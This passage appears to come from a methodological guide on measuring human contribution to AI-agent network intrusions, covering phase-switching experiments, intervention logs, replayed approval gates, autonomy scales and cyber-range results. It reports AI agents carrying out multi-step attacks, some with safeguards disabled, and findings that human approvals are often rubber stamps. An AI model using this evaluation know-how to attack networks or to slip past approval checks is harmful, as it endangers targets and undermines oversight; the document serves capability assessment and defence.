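|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Preparation and target selection | 32% |
| Reconnaissance | 58% |
| Initial access | 32% |
| Movement inside the network | 37% |
| Data collection and removal | 31% |
| All five | 77% |

The gains from individual phases do not add up to the total gain, because the rates multiply. Having the expert handle movement inside the network adds 6 points when the agent does everything else, but 11 points when the expert already does reconnaissance. An assessor who switches several phases one after another should therefore not attribute each gain to that phase alone.

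Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a fixed pipeline, in which each stage passes its output to the next. They replaced the model's output with experts' output at one stage, then at two, then at three. The pipeline reached the end of the attack in 31 percent of runs by itself, 50 percent with the experts' list of weaknesses, 53 percent when their filtering was added, and 67 percent when their ranking was added too. Each condition had 36 runs, so the step from 50 to 53 percent is a single run. Ranking the weaknesses looks like an important bottleneck, but its 14-point gain was measured with a list that was already perfect. The researchers did not replace the writing of exploits, because a correct exploit would have been nearly the same as a successful attack. The same problem arises with any phase whose result is the goal of the test.

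She can also switch a single cell of the table. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues told the models what each step of the attack was meant to achieve, such as logging in as an administrator, and left them to rank the weaknesses. Their average ranking score doubled, from 0.25 to 0.50. Much of the difficulty apparently lay in choosing the next goal rather than in judging the weaknesses against it.

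Both conditions need the same rule about retries. Suppose the agent may repeat a failed reconnaissance once without losing its earlier progress. If the second try is independent of the first, its success rate in that phase rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and overall success rises to 46 percent. The retry alone provides more than half of the expert's gain. If only the expert gets a second try, the comparison will overstate how much her skill adds.

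Of the five designs, this one usually needs the most expert time, and it needs much more when the effect is small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 31 to 58 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an assessor needs about 50 runs in each condition. Detecting a rise from 31 to 37 percent takes about 1,000. Few assessors could do that many runs for every phase, so most have to choose one or two.

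### Which phase to switch

The solo runs partly show which phases people should do. Replacing the agent with the expert in a phase multiplies overall success by the expert's success rate in that phase divided by the agent's, so the gain is largest where that ratio is highest. In the example, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 for reconnaissance and below 1.2 for every other phase.

The other half is how much time and money the phase takes when people do it. If the agent is weak in a phase that any office worker could do in ten minutes, attackers will do it themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated the time and money for each phase to find bottlenecks, which they defined as phases that need at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. They chose 13 well-known attacks from 2010 or later, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and asked ten offensive security experts at Google how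 many working days and how much in direct expenses a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. They then converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

| Stage of the Cyber Kill Chain | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
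| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These numbers are rough because one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single attack can greatly change an average. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of "actions on objectives" falls from $525,000 to $16,500. All 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so the costs of an ordinary theft of customer records could be distributed quite differently.

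The figures still help with the choice. An agent's weakness in reconnaissance matters more than an equal weakness in installation, because making up for it takes an attacker far more skilled labor. The best phase to switch is one that takes people a lot of skilled labor and in which the agent often fails, since the test then measures an obstacle that still protects real targets. Reconnaissance meets both conditions in the freight company example.

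Applying the figures to the five phases takes some judgment. The Kill Chain has no separate stage for movement inside a network, so the survey gives no cost for it. Weaponization belongs mostly to preparation, and many ranges give the agent tools and a foothold, which makes that phase unnecessary. Tests on those ranges may therefore leave out weaponization, the stage that cost people the most.

### When the hand-off changes the result

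The 31 percent is better supported than the 58 percent. The assessor measured the agent's five rates on runs that the agent itself had brought to each phase, so multiplying them gives the fraction of runs that finished. The 58 percent is a prediction about runs that nobody has made yet. It assumes that the agent does equally well in the later phases no matter who did the earlier one.

A hand-off can easily break that assumption. An expert who does the reconnaissance may leave notes on which findings she confirmed and which leads went nowhere, whereas an agent would have left a long list with errors. Suppose these notes raise the agent's success rate from 0.9 to 0.98 in initial access and from 0.8 to 0.9 in movement inside the network. Overall success is then 72 percent. Of the 41 percentage points gained, 28 come from the expert's better success rate in reconnaissance and 13 from her notes.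 The same can happen after initial access, where an expert may leave a stable connection with wide permissions, while an agent may leave a fragile one that has already set off an alarm.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose that half of the test networks are easy and half are hard, and that the agent's reconnaissance succeeds on all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Its success rate of 0.9 in initial access then comes only from easy networks. When an expert does the reconnaissance, the agent has to break into hard networks too. If it gets into half of those, its average rate in initial access falls to 0.7, and overall success is 45 percent instead of the predicted 58. The shortfall comes from the hard networks, which the agent had never reached on its own, and not from a mistake by the expert.

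Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for a related premise, that the agent's success rates from prepared states are at least as high as its rates from any state it could reach in a real operation. They stress that tests from prepared states do not check this, and they give an extreme case in which it fails. A hidden circumstance present in half of all operations determines whether all attempts in an operation succeed or all fail. When two milestones are tested separately from fresh starts, the agent passes each 50 percent of the time, and multiplying the rates gives 25 percent. But an operation that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true rate of passing both is 50 percent.

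The most direct remedy is to run the switched condition in full and compare the result with the prediction. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the phases were not independent. To find the cause, the assessor can start the agent at initial access from three states: one that the agent reached itself, one that the expert left with her full notes, and one that contains the expert's findings cut down to the same fields and length as the agent's own notes. If the agent does better from the full notes than from the cut-down version, the way the expert wrote up her findings made the difference. If it does equally well from both, and better than from its own state, the findings themselves were better. All three sets of runs should use the same networks, or differences in network difficulty will again distort the comparison.

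## Recording what people contribute during a test

An allocation table lists who is supposed to do each job, but people don't always keep to it. An operator assigned only to approve may end up explaining, repairing and checking as well. The assessor therefore needs to log every intervention, which is anything a person does from the start of a run that can affect its course. The run starts when the operator gives the agent its goal, so that instruction is the first entry.

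### Six kinds of intervention

Six categories cover most of what an operator does:

- Setting a goal: she tells the agent what to achieve, or changes this later.
- Approving: she answers yes or no to a proposal. Refusals belong here too.
- Hinting or correcting: she tells the agent something about how to reach the goal, or that it has made a mistake.
- Doing a step: she carries out part of the attack herself.
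- Checking a result: she finds out whether something the agent reported is true.
- Restarting: she gets a stalled process going again without telling the agent anything about the task.

The categories need rules for borderline cases. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, has useful rules for deciding when a person is objecting to an agent's work. Correcting, rejecting, interrupting and redirecting the agent all count as objections. A question that casts doubt on the agent's choice counts as a correction, even if it is polite. Giving the next instruction after the agent has finished does not count as an objection, and neither does supplying information the agent could not have had. Testers running an intrusion test should still log that information as a hint, because a real attacker would have had to find it.

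For each event, the assessor records the phase, the time the person spent (including reading and thinking), the information they gave the agent, and whether the agent's next actions differed from what it was doing or had proposed. Time spent only watching produces no event, so the assessor records a separate total of it for each phase. This time can be considerable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 57 percent reported that they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed.

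A separate list should record set-up work, the hours it took and whether it can be reused in other runs. The list covers the scaffold, the tools and the starting point. It should include the full text of the agent's standing instructions, because a hint written into them before the run helps the agent in the same way as a hint given during it.

Software that answers for the operator also belongs on the set-up list. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that rewrites programs in another language. While translating six programs, the agents raised 125 problems for the user. Another agent, standing in for the user, resolved 96 of them, and a person dealt with the other 29 at about five minutes each. Counting only those 29 would understate how often the system needed an answer from outside. The 29 also exclude four repairs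 that took seconds, such as restarting a hanging agent, although they include three restarts. It's easier to log every restart and let readers decide which ones matter.

### A coded log

In this invented run, the agent attacks the test copy of the freight company's network. The operator is supposed to set the goal and answer yes or no at the gates.

| Time | Phase | What the operator did | Category | Minutes | Information passed | Course changed? |
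|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Preparation | Told the agent to get the customer records | Goal | 2 | The goal | Yes |
| 0:35 | Reconnaissance | Solved a picture puzzle that blocked the agent on a website | Step | 1 | None | No |
| 1:10 | Initial access | Approved the agent's proposed way in | Approval | 1 | "Yes" | No |
| 1:50 | Movement | Restarted a frozen program | Restart | 1 | None | No |
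| 2:20 | Movement | Pointed out a backup server the agent had overlooked | Hint | 6 | Where to look | Yes |
| 3:00 | Movement | Refused a move to the mail server | Approval | 5 | "No" | Yes |
| 3:45 | Data collection | Opened the gathered files and found last year's records | Check | 12 | None | No |
| 3:57 | Data collection | Told the agent that the files were out of date | Correction | 1 | The error | Yes |
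| 4:40 | Data collection | Approved the removal of the files | Approval | 1 | "Yes" | No |

The operator went well beyond her assigned role. She made nine interventions, which took 30 minutes in total, and only four were goals or approvals. She checked only once, but that took 12 minutes, more than any other category. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is unclear about how much checking people did, and a log that doesn't list checking separately would be too. The check and the correction are separate entries because the check would have taken 12 minutes even if the files had been the right ones.

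The agent may have needed the person's help even where the last column is "no". It carried on as planned after the puzzle and the restart, but it might have got no further without that help. Neither event took any skill in breaking into networks. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found the same kind of help in ordinary web tasks, where users stepped in because the agent struggled with picture puzzles and drop-down menus.

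### Checking that two coders agree

Whether the agent's course changed is a judgment, and the assessor may be tempted to judge in favor of the result she expects. Two people should therefore code the same events independently. Suppose they do this for 50 events from several runs:

| | Coder B: changed | Coder B: unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: changed | 21 | 4 |
| Coder A: unchanged | 4 | 21 |

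They agree on 42 of the 50 events, or 84 percent. But each coder chose "changed" half the time, so they would have agreed on about 50 percent of events even by choosing at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 events, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.88.

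The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose instead that each coder marks only five of the 50 events as "changed", and only one event is marked by both. They still agree on 42 events, or 84 percent, but chance agreement is now 82 percent and kappa is only 0.11. Despite the high raw agreement, the coders barely agree on what counts as a change of course. Logs full of routine approvals will often resemble this second case.

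A low kappa usually means the coding rules need rewriting. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had two AI coders go through 41 papers and mark those whose researchers changed an agent's history or environment mid-run. One coder marked 22 papers, and the other, which applied a stricter definition, marked 13.

### Telling a real decision from a formality

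Even perfect agreement between coders would not show that an intervention affected the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell whether an earlier event caused a result or merely preceded it. In the log, the agent reached the records after the operator refused the move to the mail server, but it might also have reached them through the mail server.

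A second set of runs with automatic approval throughout would show only whether her answers helped overall. To test this one refusal on a range, the assessor can replay the run from the gate:

1. She saves the state of the network, the scaffold and the agent's memory just before the operator answers.
2. She restores that state many times. In half of the copies, software gives the operator's original answer. In the other half, it approves the proposal.
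3. In all copies, software approves every later proposal, so that only this one answer differs.
4. She subtracts the success rate with automatic approval from the success rate with the original answer.

Suppose the agent gets the right records in 14 of 20 copies after the refusal and in 5 of 20 after automatic approval. The refusal raised its chances by 45 percentage points, so the operator's decision mattered. At another gate, where the operator also refused, the agent succeeds in 13 of 20 copies after the refusal and 14 of 20 after automatic approval. That refusal seems to have made little difference, though with so few copies its true effect could be anywhere from about −34 to +24 points. Estimating the effect to within 10 points either way would take about 170 copies with each answer.

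The design resembles that of *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which tested whether AI models can repair another agent's failed run by changing one action. Canale and Soulis restored the run to the moment before the action, made the change, and let the agent continue five times. They then subtracted the agent's success rate in five continuations with its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. Giving the original answer in half of the copies serves the same purpose in the gate test. One copy of each kind would not be enough. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses similar replays to train coding agents, warns that a single pair of continuations does not establish what one action contributed.

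A replay must also reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script instead of an AI model to continue from each. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this omission. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers. In that case, the assessor can check over many gates whether restored runs with the original answers succeed about as often as the live runs did.

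She should compare other outcomes as well as success. In the same experiment, the final result was identical in all 24 states, even where the replay went differently along the way. In an intrusion test, a refusal might leave the success rate unchanged but still save the agent two hours or keep it from setting off an alarm.

When the operator simply said yes, replaying the run with automatic approval gives the agent the same answer, so the operator's approval made no difference to that run. But the operator may have read the proposal carefully and been ready to refuse a bad one. The assessor can test this by planting a bad proposal and seeing whether the operator stops it.

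Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these approvals with an automatic check. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. But the company's usage data also suggest that many approvals are a formality. Users accept 97 percent of requests for a single action, though they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. An assessor who wants approval gates to record real decisions should probably place a few at changes of plan rather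 than one at every command.

### One level for a whole system

Keeping a log takes a lot of work, and many writers instead summarize a system's autonomy with a single number. *Cybersecurity AI*, by the roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, uses a six-level scale. In this scale, "exploiting" means using a weakness to break in, and "mitigating" means applying countermeasures.

| Level | Name | What the system does by itself |
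|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing; a person works without any software |
| 1 | Manual tools | Nothing; a person makes every decision and tools carry it out |
| 2 | LLM-assisted (with a language model) | Planning |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Planning, scanning and exploiting, with people for unusual cases |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating, with human oversight |
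| 5 | Autonomous | All of these, in all conditions, without people |

The scale is useful for exposing exaggerated advertising claims. Mayoral-Vilches holds that any point at which a person can veto the system rules out Level 5. He applies this to XBOW, which searches software for security flaws and which its maker described as needing "no human input". The company's security team had reviewed XBOW's findings before submitting them to a program that pays for such reports.

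It works less well for describing an attack. Suppose one agent can break into the freight company's network but needs an expert to move around inside it, while another needs an expert to get in but can do the rest alone. Level 3 is the closest fit for both, although their users need different skills. The columns of the original scale also suit defenders better than attackers. An agent built only to attack never mitigates anything, so it can't get past Level 3 however little help it needs. The agent in the RAND test, whose operator only cleared hung processes, would share that level with tools that need an expert for every unusual case.

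The veto rule has a similar weakness, because it counts the same human involvement whether a reviewer rejects half of the findings or none. For XBOW, a log would show that the AI found the flaws and people decided which ones to report, which is more informative than the label "autonomous" or "Level 3".

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From most to least involved, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. ("Operator" is narrower here than elsewhere, and means someone who directs the work throughout.) The paper also proposes measuring an agent's level through assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it fails, a standby user may approve or reject its proposals in the next round, give advice in the one after, and become more involved in each later round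 until the agent reaches a set success rate. The user records her involvement, and the least help the agent needed to reach that rate determines its level.

This method finds the help an agent needs, while a log of one run shows only the help it got. It can take a lot of testing, though, because an agent that needs the most help has to go through all five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects. Their method gives one level per agent, but an assessor could assign the operator a role for each phase. In the invented log, the operator was an approver during initial access and something closer to a consultant during movement inside the network.

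### Reading the code instead of watching the run

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to score autonomy without running the agent. They read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building scaffolds. They rated each one as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it.

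Some of the ratings come directly from a setting in the code. AutoGen has a human input setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" asks a person for input after every step. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement.

Three researchers scored the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.67 on how the agents interact and 0.65 on human involvement, but only 0.47 on observability and 0.30 on actions. One reason for the lower agreement is that developers can add their own tools, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

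Code inspection takes little effort and is safe because it doesn't run the agent. An assessor can use it before a test to list the approval gates, then check the log for missing entries. But Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how user and agent interact, and the approval figures show how much this can matter. In the code, the setting "always" looks the same whether the person studies each proposal or accepts all of them unread. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after several failed searches. The answer depends on what the person is approving, which a log records. Code inspection is also harder to apply to real attacks, because investigators rarely have the attacker's scaffold.

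### How often people intervene in everyday use

Researchers have measured how often people intervene when agents do ordinary programming, though no comparable public data exist for attackers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who were new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, so an assessor who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that they had stopped supervising.

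People's reasons for interrupting Claude fit the six categories fairly well. In 32 percent of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they changed the requirements.

Interruptions are only a small part of what people contribute. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, but in 45.7 percent they waited until it had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A log that recorded only interruptions would have missed about nine in ten of these objections. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent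 of turns, less often than users interrupted it, so most of the human input was uninvited. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude asked more often than people interrupted. The two studies had different groups of users and may have used different definitions.

A falling number of interventions can mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking its work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That makes improvement the more likely explanation in this case. The kind of decision people make also matters. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

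AI models did most of the labeling behind these figures, and they make mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in an agent's individual actions, Claude was nearly always right when it found no one involved. But it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Many transcripts contain text written by a person that the agent is only analyzing, which Claude may mistake for involvement. In a test, the operator can avoid this error by marking each intervention as she makes it.

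## Tests in which the agent works alone from a given starting point

When nobody intervenes in a run, the operator's log contains only the goal. People still contribute a good deal beforehand by building the scaffold and choosing the starting point. Most published tests of AI intrusions are of this kind, so their results depend heavily on what the agent had when it began. AISI's results are the easiest to follow over time because it has tested several generations of models on the same two cyber ranges.

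### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, imitates a company network with four segments and about 20 computers. Experts built weaknesses into the network and arranged them in a 32-step chain that ends with control of the whole network, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps that lead to an industrial control system, a computer system that runs the machinery in a plant. The agent begins both ranges with access to the network.

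AISI limits each run by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and 16 at 100 million. The operator needs no special skill for this, only about $85 for the longer run. A step count therefore means little without its token limit. The averages at the higher limit are also less certain. For three of the older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

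At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. The best single run in the comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and, at the time, 14 hours for the whole attack, so the remaining ten steps contained more than half of the work. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never completed more than three.

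Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With ten attempts per version, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, so the range could measure little further progress.

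Weaker models still stall partway, and it can be hard to tell why. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. If it lacks the skill, the human operator would have to know how to attack networks, but if the problem is long plans, a better scaffold might be enough.

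### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run of its first test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished; an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done very well on The Last Ones, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

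The Zero Energy network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. Its designers followed many standard security practices and deliberately left no route for an attacker. This shifts work from people to the agent, which has to find out whether a way through exists. In The Last Ones, the agent could count on one because the designers had planned an attack and built a network in which it works. The agents on Zero Energy received only the objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

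| Median successful run | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time is a better guide to how long an operator would have to keep an agent running.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this leaves an attacker fewer ways in as well as less to search.

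The agents also began with a connection to the network and no login details, as planned, but a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI says that they effectively started as though an attacker had already gained a foothold. The 12 successes are real, but nobody knows how many there would have been from the intended position. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of the range, with one start outside the network and one inside.

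### What the starting point leaves out

The scores on The Last Ones cover only the later of the five phases of an intrusion. AISI chose the target and placed the agent in the network, so people had in effect done the early phases by building the test.

The freight company shows how much this can matter. The invented agent there finished 31 percent of its attacks. If the assessor had started it inside the network, only the last two phases, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.95, would have remained:

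0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

The same agent would have scored 76 percent. Both numbers would be correct, but the lower one applies to an attacker who starts with nothing, and the higher one to an attacker who has bought stolen login details and needs an agent for the rest.

Leaving defenders out of a test removes a job altogether rather than handing it to people. In a defended network, somebody has to keep the intrusion quiet and regain access if the defenders close it off.

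The starting point also includes the condition of the range. In RAND's tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one agent use progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. An assessor who doesn't restore the range before each run may credit an agent with work that an earlier one did.

### Two tests that vary the starting point

AISI's published results don't measure how much the starting point helps the agent, because each range has only one starting point. Two other tests from 2026 give some indication.

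*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), released in June, presents a test with two parts. In the first, the agent starts outside with only the address of a web application and has to find and exploit as many weaknesses as it can. There are 110 weaknesses across 15 real applications. In the second, the agent gets the address of one entry point to a company-like network and has to take over as many of the relevant computers as possible. The eight networks contain 156 internal computers, 113 of them decoys. To prove that it controls a computer, the agent leaves a marker file there. Software checks for the file, so a false report of success earns no credit.

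The researchers then repeated the tests with hints. For the web applications, the hints listed the vulnerable pages and, at the next level, the type of weakness in each. For the networks, they included a map and then details of the weaknesses. An attacker would normally have to get this information through reconnaissance. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the best results in both parts.

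| GPT-5.5's success rate | Address only | With more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Inside company-like networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

Information alone doubled the agent's success rate on web applications and added almost 15 percentage points inside the networks. But even with it, the agent failed at more than half of the tasks, so it had difficulties beyond finding the weaknesses.

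On web applications, agents mostly stayed on the pages that were easy to reach. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the weaknesses two interactions from the start page and 11 percent of those six away. Inside the networks, agents spent much of their budget on computers with nothing to exploit. In one failed run, the agent broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it for the login details that would have taken it further. Agents also repeatedly set off decoy services meant to detect intruders. This would have mattered a good deal to a real operator but would have carried no penalty in The Last Ones.

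The limits on each run also contributed. AgentCyberRange stopped agents after two hours, or earlier if they reached 150 actions on a web application or 500 inside a network. A two-hour limit would have cut off even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. The results compare mid-2026 agents fairly under tight limits, but they may well understate what the same agents could do if they ran for a whole weekend.

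*The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), by the American defense contractor Booz Allen, varies the model's starting access instead of its starting information. It introduced the Kill Chain Attainment Score, with results for 18 models. The score measures how far a model gets through seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access (obtaining passwords and the like), privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions), lateral movement and the final objective, full control of the network. Each model attacks the network both with an employee's login details and without any. Booz Allen checks the model's progress against the network's logs.

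Four of the 18 models reached full control, but only Claude Mythos did so from outside without login details. The other three must have depended on the credentials, so the number of models that could take over this network was one or four, depending on whether a person had first stolen a password. About two-thirds of the models reliably got in from outside, which suggests that initial access was not the main obstacle for many of them. They stalled later, often just short of full control.

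Some of those stalls may be due to the scaffold. To measure the models themselves, Booz Allen gave them an attacker's computer but no further scaffold. When it added an attack harness, its term for a scaffold built for intrusions, Claude Sonnet rivaled Mythos. The ranking has also changed quickly. In Booz Allen's October 28 update, which covers 30 models, Claude Opus 5 gained full control in every attempt from both starting points.

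| Test | Where the agent starts | What counts as progress | Where agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | Steps completed, out of 32 | Weaker models stall partway; the best complete nearly all |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | Steps completed, out of 7 | Early models within three steps; a later Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Connected, without login details, but with more access than intended | Control of the research systems | GPT-5.6 Sol never finished; both Astra models always did |
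| AgentCyberRange, web applications | Outside, with a web address | Weaknesses exploited | Before reaching pages deep in the application |
| AgentCyberRange, networks | At one entry point | Computers taken over | On decoys, or after missing clues on computers they had already taken |
| Kill Chain Attainment Score | With and without an employee's login details | Progress through seven stages | Most got in but fell short of full control |

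### How to write the starting point into a result

"Mythos Preview completed a corporate network attack in 3 of 10 attempts" is true, but readers could easily think the model broke into the network. A fuller version would be: "Mythos Preview started inside an undefended simulated network, with a goal set by the testers and a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed all 32 steps without intervention in 3 of 10 runs." The assessor can add that the test did not cover target selection, reconnaissance from outside or initial access.

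Those phases are better labeled "not tested" than listed as human work, because AISI's staff built a network and put the agent in it rather than breaking into one. The result therefore gives no estimate of how much effort the early phases would take or who could do them. It also means that in a complete run, the AI carried out 100 percent of the steps after initial access, not 100 percent of the whole intrusion.

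If a test's actual starting point differs from the planned one, the reported result should include the actual one. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took control of the research systems in all 12 runs, starting from a position close to that of an intruder with a foothold. The test does not support the stronger claim that the model "autonomously broke into a hardened network."

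### Why steps and completed runs can rank models differently

Suppose two agents attempt The Last Ones ten times each. The first stops at step 25 every time. The second finishes five runs and stops at step 5 in the other five. The first agent has the higher average, 25 steps against 18.5, but only the second ever completes the attack. An expert who could do the last seven steps by hand would prefer the first agent, while a novice could only use the second, restarting it whenever it got stuck.

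AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview show how a few complete runs can raise an average. The model's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than the average of 16 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs it completed.

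In Booz Allen's first ranking, a model with a higher score did not always get further in the intrusion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 and got no further than credential access, while GLM-5.2 scored 47 and reached full control. Three other models all scored 34, although one stopped at initial access, one at credential access and one at lateral movement. This is probably because the score reflects progress over repeated runs from both starting points, while the stage listed beside it is the furthest the model got. Opus 5 took control in every attempt without earning full marks (the highest score of any American model in the October update was 86), so the score must depend on something besides the final stage.

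The number of attempts can also change how models rank. On AgentCyberRange's networks, Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth of six on the first attempt with 12 percent, behind Qwen-3.7-Max with 20 percent. When results were averaged over three attempts, Opus 4.7 came second with 15 percent and Qwen fell to 13 percent. The rates for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 trials in which it refused to continue, though these would also have been failures for an operator.

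Completion rates also exaggerate changes in ability, because an agent has to pass every step to finish. If each of 32 steps succeeds with the same probability and one failure ends the run, the results look like this:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 27 | 72% |

The average triples, while the completion rate rises more than twentyfold. A similar effect may explain part of the jump on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing and GPT-6 Astra solved everything it finished. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large but less extreme improvement on another set of tests that require a full attack workflow, with the average success rate rising from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

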